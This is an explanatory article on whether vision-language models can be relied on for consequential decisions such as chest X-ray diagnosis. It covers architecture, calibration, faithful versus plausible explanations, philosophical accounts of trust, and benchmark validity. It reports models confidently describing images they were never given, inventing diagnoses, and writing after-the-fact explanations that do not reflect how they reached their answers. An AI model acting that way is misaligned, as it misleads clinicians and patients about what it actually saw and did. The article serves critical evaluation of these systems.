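# When to trust a vision-language model with a consequential decision: calibration, transparency and tested explanations

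## How vision-language models answer questions about images

A vision-language model (VLM) is an artificial intelligence system that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, a user can give it an X-ray and ask whether a bone is broken. Most VLMs are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with extra components that convert images into a form the language model can process. The user often gets a confidence figure and an explanation along with the answer. In some uses, a wrong answer can seriously harm someone and is hard to undo, so it is important to know what would justify relying on the system.

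Companies have pushed furthest into decisions of that kind in radiology, where several are building systems that draft the report a radiologist would otherwise dictate. According to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*, a company release of November 2026, its VLMs had drafted reports for nearly 8 million exams by October 22, at more than 37,000 a day. Radiologists review, edit and sign those drafts under a research protocol, and the company may not yet sell the models in the United States. Harrison.ai's drafting software is also investigational, though the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted it a "breakthrough" designation, as the company announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives a developer closer contact with the agency during review but is not an approval. In the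 European Union, a2z Radiology AI obtained certification in November 2026 for software that detects 182 findings on CT scans and supports report drafting. The FDA has cleared software that detects and locates abnormalities on chest X-rays, as Hall (2026) reported in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*. That software is derived from a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

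Outside medicine, blind and low-vision people photograph things with their phones and ask a VLM what they are. Software agents use VLMs to interpret a screen and operate it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which documents a widely used open model, lists this among the intended uses and describes training data made for it. Carmakers' researchers also study VLMs for driving, another proposed use, though the evidence there is more limited.

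Most of the evidence is about chest X-rays. Hospitals produce an expert's written report with nearly every image, and some have released the images and reports in bulk. *Clinical AI in Radiology*, a review by Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), attributes the field's concentration on chest X-rays mainly to these collections, above all MIMIC-CXR. Researchers can score a model against the reports with little effort, thousands of images at a time. No comparable archive pairs blind people's photographs with expert descriptions, so people judging models for other settings often have to rely on results from radiology, which may not apply.

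### From pixels to words

A vision-language model usually has an image encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into square patches, for example of 16 by 16 pixels (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). It turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers, then updates each vector using the others, so the vector for a patch at the edge of a lung also carries information about the surrounding tissue.

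A language model cannot use these vectors directly. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has learned a vector for each one. The connecting network, or projector, therefore maps the patch vectors into the same numerical space as the token vectors. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole system compactly. For an image x and a question q, the encoder E produces V = E(x), the projector P produces Z = P(V), and the language model f gives the probability of an answer a:

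p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

Here emb(q) is the question as a sequence of token vectors, and the square brackets join the two sequences end to end. The language model processes the projected patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings". Details vary between models. Qwen3-VL's projector, for example, merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token, so a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches would enter the language model as 1,024 visual tokens.

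The answer then comes out one token at a time. At each step the language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token and appends it to the text so far. The longer text is the input for the next step. Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *CWCD*, give the formula for a chest X-ray report r, with visual tokens v and instructions u:

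P(r | v, u) = P(r₁ | v, u) × P(r₂ | v, u, r₁) × P(r₃ | v, u, r₁, r₂) × …

Each new word thus depends on the image, on the instructions and on every word already written.

The parts differ in size and training. In Lee and colleagues' largest system, the encoder has about 400 million adjustable numbers (parameters), the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion. The language model was trained to write from text before it received any images. Qwen3-VL also starts from a trained language model. Its developers first train the projector alone, then all the parts together.

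### Why the text can come from the question alone

These formulas allow a model to answer without relying on the image. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token whatever precedes it, and its training on text has taught it which answers usually follow which questions. If the words "Does this chest X-ray show" make "Yes" likely, the visual tokens may shift that probability a lot, a little or hardly at all, and the answer will be equally fluent in each case. In the extreme case, called a mirage, a model confidently describes an image that nobody supplied.

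Lee and colleagues tested how well a model could answer from the question alone by running it with and without the images on MMMU, a set of exam questions from many academic subjects, each with a picture. It scored 71.4% with the images and 63.6% without them, where random guessing would give 26.4%. The images added 20 points on accounting questions, whose figures tend to be in the picture, but nothing on art questions. These results may understate what images contribute in other systems, because the researchers kept the language model fixed and trained only the projector, whereas most current VLMs have their parts trained jointly. The projector's output did contain visual information, since a simple classifier applied to it could separate an object from its background with an AUROC of 0.96. (AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) So the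 relevant information can reach the language model and still have little effect on the answer.

A model can also score well on some questions about chest X-rays without seeing the images. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked a medical language model yes-or-no questions without giving it any image. It scored 91.8% on 452 questions about findings that were all present, but it tended strongly to answer yes, and always answering yes would have scored 100% on those questions. One of the five VLMs in the study, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes every time, whatever X-ray it received. Three of the other four did respond to the image, so the result applies to particular models and tests rather than to the VLM design itself.

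Long answers pose a further difficulty because the model's own earlier words become a growing part of its input. Srivastava and colleagues took 100 X-rays and tracked attention, the weights that govern how strongly each new token draws on each earlier one, while a model called LLaVA-Rad wrote its reports. As a report grew, the weight on the image fell and the weight on the text rose. They suspect that this shift leads the model to invent findings that often accompany those it has already reported. For example, after "enlarged heart", it may write "fluid in the lungs" even if the X-ray shows no fluid. They measured the shift in attention, but its link to invented findings is a hypothesis, and attention weights are an imperfect guide to what influences an output.

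### What the user sees beside the answer

A model may write a confidence figure such as "95%" as part of its text, generating it token by token like any other words, or software may compute the figure from the token probabilities. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a common method of computing it, which multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each permitted answer and divides the result by the total for all permitted answers. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.57 as its first word and "No" 0.03, with the remaining 0.40 spread over openings such as "The" or "There". If only "Yes" and "No" are permitted, "Yes" gets 0.57 / 0.60, or 95%. That figure depends on which answers the person using the method permits. Neither method guarantees calibration, which would mean that about 95 of every 100 answers with a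 confidence of 95% are correct.

A heatmap marks the regions of an image that are said to have influenced the answer. Software may build it from the model's attention weights or from how much the answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. Some VLMs can also mark a region by generating the coordinates of a box as text.

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations that a model writes before its answer from those it writes after. When the explanation comes first (a chain of thought), it becomes part of the input for the answer, so the answer depends on it at least formally. But the input also includes the image and the question, and the model may base its answer on them regardless of the explanation. When the explanation comes afterwards, it cannot have produced the answer. The model has already answered "yes", for example, and naturally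 continues with text that supports "yes".

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers distinguish between an explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In its example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with reasons, and assumes the model based its prediction on them.

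Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspection, since a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Nor is an explanation necessarily faithful because it helps people make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its output is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, although the highlights never show what drove the output. One can test faithfulness by intervention, such as erasing the regions that a heatmap marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness is unattainable, and they call for measures of how faithful an explanation is.

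Whether an explanation is true of the image is a separate question. In an example from He and colleagues, a VLM was asked what time of day a photograph reflects. It wrongly answered "Noon", citing a clock on a building and shadows that it said suggested a high sun. The clock was there, but the explanation never gave the time it showed, and the shadows did not support the claim. A sighted user could quickly check all this, but a blind user has only the text. Being able to check the image is also why a radiologist with the X-ray on the screen may get some use out of an unfaithful explanation, since it points to something she can look for herself.

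Developers can directly train a model to produce plausible reasoning. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model meant to reason step by step like a radiologist. The researchers had recordings of radiologists thinking aloud for only 100 cases, so they had a language model rewrite about 100,000 ordinary reports in that style to train on. In their published sample, the original report is a few lines long and mentions a small collapsed lung on the right, a chest tube, some fluid and an enlarged heart. The rewritten version also says that the windpipe is clear, the ribs are not fractured and the collapse is in the lower lobe, none of which is in the original. The researchers acknowledge that rewriting can add "mild speculation", but expect the volume and variety of the data to outweigh it. A later training stage rewarded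 the model for naming the right abnormalities in the right format. This may well improve its answers, but neither stage checked whether the stated reasoning matched how the model reached them.

### One case: a collapsed lung

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung partly or wholly collapses. It can be fatal if nobody recognizes it promptly. On a chest X-ray, it typically appears as a sharply bounded dark area along the edge of the lung, without the fine markings of blood vessels, according to *Chest X-ray Pneumothorax Segmentation Using EfficientNet-B4 Transfer Learning in a U-Net Architecture* (2025).

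Suppose a doctor in an emergency department gives a VLM a chest X-ray and asks whether it shows a collapsed lung. The model answers "yes, 95%", marks a region at the top of the right lung, and writes that the edge of the lung is visible there with no vessel markings beyond it. Suppose also that the patient does have a collapsed lung. Several things could still be wrong, and the doctor could not detect most of them from this one correct answer:

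- The model may answer yes to nearly every question of this form, as LLaVA-Med-7B did, and would have given the same answer for a healthy patient.
- It may have responded to a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer without the skill in question. The well-known one here is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier image classifier with an AUROC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. Such a system does worst on the untreated patients who most need it. The size of the problem varies: in their own test of MedCLIP, a model trained to match X-rays with medical text, the gap was only 0.840 against 0.812, and some of the drain labels were wrong.
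- The 95% may not correspond to any real rate of success. It may also be silent about the evidence: the models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the region radiologists had marked than when it did not.
- The marked region may have played no part. If someone blacked it out, the model might still answer "yes, 95%".
- The region may be on the wrong side of the chest, or the collapse much larger than the text suggests. "Yes" would remain correct, and a doctor who acted on the rest could do harm.
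- The reasons may be the textbook signs of a collapsed lung, which a language model can recite for any patient once the word "yes" is in place.

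## What trust in a machine requires: the philosophical arguments

Even if the doctor with the X-ray later learns that the answer was right, this does not show that she was justified in relying on it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what would justify her. Some deny that "trust" is the right word for a person's attitude to a machine. A larger dispute is whether a good record of correct answers is enough, or whether someone must also understand how the system arrives at them.

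### Reliance and trust

Much of the modern discussion goes back to *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the moral philosopher Annette Baier. She started from the fact that people cannot guard everything they care about and must leave some of it to others. She held that trusting someone means relying on their good will, and not just on their habits or fears. Relying only on someone's habits leaves a person open to disappointment if those habits change, but not to betrayal, which requires trust. In her later lectures, *Trust*, Baier added that trust usually includes believing that the other person is competent.

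Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, uses this distinction to argue that people can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it. In one of his examples, a burglar notices that a homeowner leaves at 9am and returns at 7pm every Monday, and plans a burglary around it. The burglar relies on her but hardly trusts her, whereas a patient who goes back to his doctor of 15 years both relies on her and trusts her. Baier says the difference is the doctor's good will, and Russell Hardin says it is that she takes the patient's interests into account because they are his. On other accounts, the patient thinks the doctor ought to help, and does not merely predict that she will. Hatherley argues that an AI system cannot be trusted on any of these accounts, since it has no motives and nobody can sensibly blame it. If it misses a fatal illness, people will blame the designers, the supervising clinician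 or the hospital. He would therefore replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

He also worries that if AI systems come to outperform doctors, doctors will be obliged to defer to them, and patients will depend on something they cannot trust in the full sense. But he expects little effect on trust if doctors use AI as they use a thermometer.

Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies that if trust requires motives, it is trivial that an algorithm does not qualify, and complaining about this is misplaced. He thinks people mostly care whether the outputs are accurate and consistent. He also cites the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's account, on which an artificial agent is trustworthy if people believe it will do what it is supposed to do. This seems too lenient for high-stakes decisions, because people can believe this about a system that does not do what it is supposed to. *Intentional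 machines* argues instead that AI systems carry the intentions of the people who built them, which makes trust a plausible attitude towards them.

Mainz seems right about the decision itself. A doctor wondering whether to act on "yes, 95%" needs to know how likely the answer is to be wrong, and the system's lack of good will has no bearing on that. But Hatherley is still right that some person or organization has to answer for the system's mistakes, and blaming the AI does not identify who that is.

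### Warranted and unwarranted trust

Trust is a response, and people should try to give it to the trustworthy and refuse it to others. More trust is not a sensible goal in itself. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and placed their savings with him. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, she calls trustworthiness more important than trust.

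Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, turn this idea into definitions for AI. On their account, trust is always trust that a system will keep a particular commitment, which they call a contract. One contract might be "detects a collapsed lung on X-rays taken in this emergency department", and another "does no worse for women than for men". For a person H, a model M and a contract C:

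- M is trustworthy to C if M is capable of maintaining C.
- H trusts M to C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions. If H perceives no risk, there is no trust.
- H's trust is warranted if M's trustworthiness causes it. This means that a change in M's ability to maintain C could change H's trust.

Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model's predictions because the model has a polished interface. Companies with large budgets may produce both good interfaces and good models, so the two often go together. But if someone secretly made the predictions worse, this user would trust the model as much as before. The same would be true of a doctor who believes "yes, 95%" because the accompanying text reads like a radiologist's. Her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent, though in that case nothing will go wrong. Researchers could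 use this definition to test whether users' trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model better or worse, and measuring it again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

Jacovi and Miller also point out that trusting a model to be correct differs from believing that it has a high score. Two models might each answer half of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, one by guessing at random and the other by doing better on some kinds of case than on others. If the user learns from an explanation which kinds the second model handles better, she can put some trust in it, because she can tell which answers to rely on. Similarly, she may have no way to recognize the errors of a model that is right 95% of the time.

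They distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Trust is intrinsic if the user understands how the model really reasons and finds that this matches her idea of good reasoning, as with a doctor who cites respectable studies. Trust is extrinsic if it comes from the model's behavior, as with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. Extrinsic trust is in effect trust in the evaluation, so it depends on correct labels, test cases that resemble future ones, largely stable conditions, and a score that measures what the contract promises. The dispute about explanation is largely about whether extrinsic trust is enough.

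### The case for demonstrated reliability

Medicine already relies on treatments nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilizes mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this theory was false. Such cases suggest that careful testing is more important than a convincing account of the mechanism. Alex John London, whom Hatherley quotes, holds that anyone who wants to secure trust must treat a system's accuracy relative to the alternatives as "a central concern". If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because its workings are easier to follow, some patients' diagnoses will be missed as a result.

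Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, also argue that explanations cannot give people the reason to trust a model that they want from them. Suppose a program P produces a heatmap meant to show how an opaque model A works. The doctor now has an appealing picture and believes that it represents A. But P is also an algorithm whose workings she cannot follow, so she needs a reason to believe P, just as she did with A.

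Their alternative is computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses, which medical staff may believe because the system is reliable, whether or not they can follow its calculations. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence for reliability, which they take from earlier work on computer simulations:

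- comparison of the system's outputs with known solutions and experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is just an artifact of the way the model was built
- the history of the system's successes and failures in use
- the judgment of experts.

The argument about P and A proves less than it seems to, because a heatmap can be useful evidence even if the program that produces it is opaque. If a heatmap method passes many tests in which someone erases the marked regions, we have reason to trust it on the same grounds that Durán and Jongsma recommend for trusting the model itself. They would also add transparency to their list. They even call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, which is hard to square with their claim that reliabilism does not require it.

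Durán and Jongsma also do not think that a reliable result settles what a doctor should do. Suppose a reliable algorithm flags a premature baby as at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could say they were putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors must still deliberate, and that they can be responsible for using a system they do not fully understand, as they already are with MRI scanners.

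### What an average can hide

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 chest X-rays. Its fixed machine took 900 of them, and the model is right on 96% of these. The other 100 come from a portable machine that staff wheel to patients too ill to move, and the model is right on only 60% of those. Its overall accuracy is (864 + 60) / 1,000, or 92.4%, even though it does badly on the sickest patients. It could also get worse for everyone if the hospital bought a new scanner.

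A defender of reliabilism can reply that the hospital should test the portable X-rays separately and repeat the tests when the equipment changes. Durán and Jongsma note that reliability differs between institutions, citing Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. But separate testing only protects the groups that somebody thought to test. Few people would have thought to separate patients with and without chest drains before researchers found that a model could use the drain as a shortcut. VLMs are harder still to test because they accept any question. A model's accuracy on "Is there a collapsed lung?" is weak evidence of its accuracy on "Is the tube in the right place?", and nobody can test every question that a user might type. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) also connects the problem of opacity to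 whether a model's performance will carry over to new cases.

Critics and defenders of opaque models can both draw on a well-known example about pneumonia. A neural network trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die rated those with asthma as less likely to die than others. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the scores to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger. Critics conclude that somebody has to look inside a model to catch such problems. Defenders answer that the model correctly predicted deaths under ordinary care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision for which nobody had validated it. Both have a point, since a trial of the intended use could have exposed the problem, but inspection could have done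 so before any patient was at risk.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They agree that explanations cannot replace rigorous evaluation, but they see no need to choose between the two. Explanations can help developers discard a clinically implausible model before a trial, which is valuable because trials are slow and expensive and their participants often differ from ordinary patients. Cinà and colleagues also think the comparison with drugs is misguided, because medicine demands different levels of understanding for different tools. For example, only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because it can fail in ways they need to control. AI can become unreliable when its input data change, rely on misleading correlations, or treat some groups worse than others. Because it can also spread very quickly, Cinà and colleagues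 want more oversight of it than of other health interventions.

These are good reasons for developers and inspectors to study how a model works, but weaker reasons to show an explanation to a doctor treating a single patient.

### Can an explanation vouch for one decision?

According to Cinà and colleagues, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues argued in 2021 that explanation techniques can be useful for studying a system in general but not for judging an individual case. Users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for the case at hand, so they fall back on unsupported intuition. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk by Ghassemi, instead presents explanations as a way to help people audit and monitor systems and catch their flaws and biases.

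Cinà and colleagues accept much of the objection for images. A pixel has no meaning on its own. If a heatmap marks an area where a doctor recognizes a kidney, she can't tell whether the model also recognized a kidney or responded to something else there. They argue that medical records are different. If an explanation lists a patient's weight and blood sugar as factors in a prediction, a doctor knows what those are and can judge whether the prediction is sensible. She may even notice that the model treated a worrying test result as harmless. This is a fair reply for records, but it does little to answer the objection for VLMs, which are built to interpret images.

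The written explanations that VLMs produce don't solve this problem. A doctor can check the statement "the edge of the lung is visible" against the X-ray, but even if it is true, it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Recent work is also critical of the explanation methods available now. *Towards Trustworthy Multimodal AI Systems*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk by Agarwal, calls heatmaps and similar tools insufficient for models that combine images and text. Most of these tools were designed for a single type of input, so they do not show how the image and the question interact to produce an answer. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, finds after-the-fact explanations unstable and often inconsistent with the model's actual logic, and warns that they can add uncertainty.

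Cinà and colleagues would respond that these are reasons to improve the methods and train the users. They note that many researchers misuse p-values, yet nobody takes this as an argument for giving up significance testing. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) also finds current methods unsatisfactory, but asks only that a doctor be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output. Blackman's 2025 review of the debate finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This seems a reasonable place to draw the line, provided the person overseeing the system can catch its mistakes, which experiments with users would have to test.

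### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build models that people can understand directly. She rejects the choice that most of this debate takes for granted, between an opaque model with an explanation and one without. An interpretable model, in her sense, has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, and so is its own explanation.

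Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the original. She argues that it must sometimes be wrong, because if it matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which those are. Even if the two models' outputs always agreed, they could rely on different factors. For example, a model might predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again using age and criminal history but not race. Both factors are correlated with race in the available data, so a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well by using race. Anyone relying on that explanation would then think a defendant's prediction was due to his being black, although the original model never used race.

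She also criticizes heatmaps, which show which parts of an image a model uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the heatmaps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "flute" look almost the same for a single picture. Researchers usually publish only the heatmap for the correct label, so readers don't see the problem.

Rudin rejects the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features. COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again, relies on more than 130 factors. According to Rudin, a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. The long questionnaire also leaves more room for typing errors. At an error rate of 1%, more than half of completed forms would contain at least one. In her own work on failures in New York City's electrical grid,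 the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed set of data. Being able to interpret the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the results significantly.

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong is convincing only for explanations that are supposed to be complete. The statement "Blacking out the left lung does not change this answer" leaves out nearly everything about how the model works, but it can be true, and a doctor might want to know it. The argument also does not quite fit a VLM's written reasons, because the VLM produces them itself, without a second model. But those reasons can also be unfaithful, so her underlying complaint still applies.

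A bigger difficulty is that an interpretable alternative may not exist. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define in that field, although she thinks developers can build some forms of it into a model without losing accuracy. This is plausible for a fixed question, such as whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, where a network could, for instance, compare parts of the image with stored examples. But a blind person may ask a VLM about a medicine packet in the morning and a bus stop in the afternoon. It is hard to see what constraint on the structure of such a system would make it understandable, given that the language model alone can have hundreds of billions of parameters. Rudin wrote that she had not yet met a high-stakes application that required a complete black box, but her experience was in areas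 like criminal justice and financial risk, where much of the data comes in tables.

Durán and Jongsma ask whether insisting on interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI. Cinà and colleagues are closer to Rudin and recommend a simple, transparent model wherever one will do. That advice applies to VLMs too. Someone with one fixed question should first find out whether a narrower model can answer it.

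### Five claims behind a verdict of "trustworthy for this use"

*Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025) reports that experts agreed on a minimal definition of trust: giving an AI system discretion over a specific health care task. Under this definition, as with Jacovi and Miller's contracts, a judgment that a system can be trusted has to specify the use. For a VLM in a high-stakes decision, that judgment may have to support five claims, and the positions above disagree about most of them.

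1. The system uses the image. A strict reliabilist could treat this as optional, since accurate answers are accurate however the model gets them. In practice it matters to reliabilists as well, because a model that ignores the X-ray is unlikely to stay accurate when the mix of patients changes. For Rudin the claim is too weak, because knowing that a model uses a region does not tell anyone how.

2. Its accuracy holds for the intended cases. Nobody in the debate rejects this, but several think that it is not enough. Durán and Jongsma hold that it justifies believing a result but not yet acting on it. Hatherley would say that it supports reliance and never trust. Rudin would still object to an opaque model if an interpretable one were as accurate.

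3. Its confidence shows when to hand over to a person. This follows from Jacovi and Miller's view that trust in correctness requires some way to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. It matters less to someone who thinks that a sufficiently low average error rate is enough, or who expects a doctor to review every case anyway.

4. Any explanation shown is faithful and helps its user. This is the most disputed claim. Ghassemi and colleagues doubt that present methods can support it for individual decisions, and Rudin thinks that after-the-fact explanations of opaque models cannot be fully faithful at all. Cinà and colleagues would settle for imperfect explanations with known weaknesses and trained users. A reliabilist can avoid the issue by showing no explanation, since the claim only covers explanations that users see.

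5. Outsiders can check all this, and failures get noticed. O'Neill's advice to place trust intelligently is impossible to follow without evidence that people can examine. Durán and Jongsma weaken the claim in one respect, because they consider it unviable to audit a complex algorithm by surveying its code, but their own approach depends on validation results and a record of failures. Rudin wants outsiders to be able to inspect the model itself, and she observes that companies profit from keeping theirs secret. Some of this depends on institutions more than on software. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* (2025) warns against defining trustworthy AI in technical terms alone, and if Hatherley is right about blame, somebody other than the model has to answer for the failures that come to light.

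## Benchmark scores and what they measure

Researchers usually judge whether a VLM can answer questions about images by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of images with questions and an answer key. The score is the percentage of the model's answers that match the key. MicroVQA, for example, has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, and ReXVQA has roughly 696,000 about chest X-rays from four American health systems. A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers, but a correct free-text answer can be worded in many ways, so researchers often have a second language model compare free-text answers with the key.

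Someone who cites a score of 70% on MicroVQA usually wants to infer that the model can interpret microscope images, including ones outside the test. That inference fails if the new images are too different from those in the test, or if the model found its answers without interpreting the images at all. Researchers in psychology and education call the second failure a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, if a teacher leaves the words on the blackboard during a spelling test, the scores will be high and repeatable, but they will measure copying rather than spelling.

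With image questions, the wording of the question can play the part of the blackboard. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, express how much the image V can add to what the question Q already reveals about the answer A:

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains given the image as well. The difference between them is the information the image adds. If the answer to 90% of the questions of some form is "yes", H(A | Q) is only 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if yes and no are equally common, so the image can add at most 0.47 bits. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the information the image adds equals the gap in training loss between the best model that uses images and the best model that ignores them. Where this gap is small, training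 does little to make a model use the image, and both kinds of model will get similar scores on a test made of similar questions.

### Questions about images that nobody supplied

Researchers can test whether a model can answer a benchmark's questions from the wording alone by removing the images, as Lee and colleagues did with MMMU. Asadi and colleagues did this with leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and published their results in March 2026. Ahmed and colleagues credit them with the term "mirage".

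One of the team's tests, Phantom-0, has 200 open questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as X-rays, handwriting and license plates. The team sent each question as text alone, without mentioning that there was no image. They counted a reply as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned the missing image nor showed any uncertainty. On average, the models confidently described nonexistent images more than 60% of the time. GPT-5 wrote a standard-format radiology report on a nonexistent chest X-ray, describing clear lungs and no collapsed lung. Asked about the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

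The mirage rate was lower in the companies' chat apps than in the interfaces that software developers use, but it rose again when the team added the line "Number of attachments: 1". A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence also made mirages more frequent in nearly every model. Hospital software may send a model instructions like these, so if an image fails to upload, the hospital may get a diagnosis instead of an error message. When the team repeatedly asked Gemini-3-Pro for diagnoses, the ones it invented tended towards serious disease.

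The 60% figure is probably roughly right but not exact. Ahmed and colleagues reused the judging prompt on replies to plain black images. The prompt counted 33 replies as mirages out of 136 that a more careful judge found to acknowledge the problem. But other researchers have found similar rates with different tests. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) reports rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 VLMs. Ahmed and colleagues, who try to fix the problem by training models to decline, found rates of 45% to 88% in unmodified open models when the image was blank or belonged to another question.

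### How much accuracy survives without the images

Phantom-0 has no answer key, since there is nothing to be right about. To see how mirages affect ordinary benchmarks, the team ran four frontier models, meaning the most capable ones then available, on six benchmarks with and without the images. They defined a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

The models kept about 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when the images were removed. The prompts were the same in both conditions, so they still referred to images. A high mirage score shows how many of a benchmark's points a model can earn without seeing anything. Because most of the prompts required the model to choose an answer, the score does not show that it would have answered if it had been free to decline.

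MedXpertQA-MM contains 2,000 expert-level medical questions with five options each. GPT-5.1 answered 877 of them (43.9%) correctly without the images and 65.5% with them, so the images raised its accuracy by about 22 percentage points. The mirage score divides accuracy without the images by accuracy with them, which gives 43.9 / 65.5, or about 0.67.

The ratio can mislead because it doesn't correct for chance. A model that picked options at random without the images would score 20%, and if it scored 65.5% with them, its mirage score would be 0.31 although it had learned nothing from the text. Subtracting those 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's scores gives a ratio of 23.9 / 45.5, or about 0.52. Chance matters even more for yes-or-no questions, where a model that scores 75% with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 0.67. The difference between the two accuracies is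 easier to interpret than their ratio, and the team also recommends reporting it.

The team says that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added, which means a mirage score above 50%. Some of their own counts do not fit this. In the run they used to build a filter for benchmarks, Gemini-3-Pro correctly answered 758 of the MedXpertQA-MM questions (37.9%) without images and 77.8% with them, for a mirage score of 49%. Its mirage score on MicroVQA was 47%. The settings may have differed between runs, but on these two benchmarks the images seem to have added more to Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy than it achieved without them.

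The benefit of images also varies widely between benchmarks. Ahmed and colleagues gave ten sets of questions to five commercial and open models. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, average accuracy rose from 12% without images to 89% with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it rose from 41% to 43%. That two-point gain is far smaller than the 22 points GPT-5.1 gained on the same benchmark, perhaps because Ahmed and colleagues capped most answers at 128 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. How much images help thus depends on the questions, the model and how researchers run it. A reader who sees only a score of 65.5% on MedXpertQA-MM can't tell how much the images contributed.

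### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

The wording of benchmark questions can contain more clues to the answers than a person would notice. The mirage team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from the public training portion of ReXVQA, with the X-rays removed. The model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its earlier training data is unlikely to have included the benchmark. On a held-out test set, the newly trained model outscored human radiologists and all the frontier models in the comparison.

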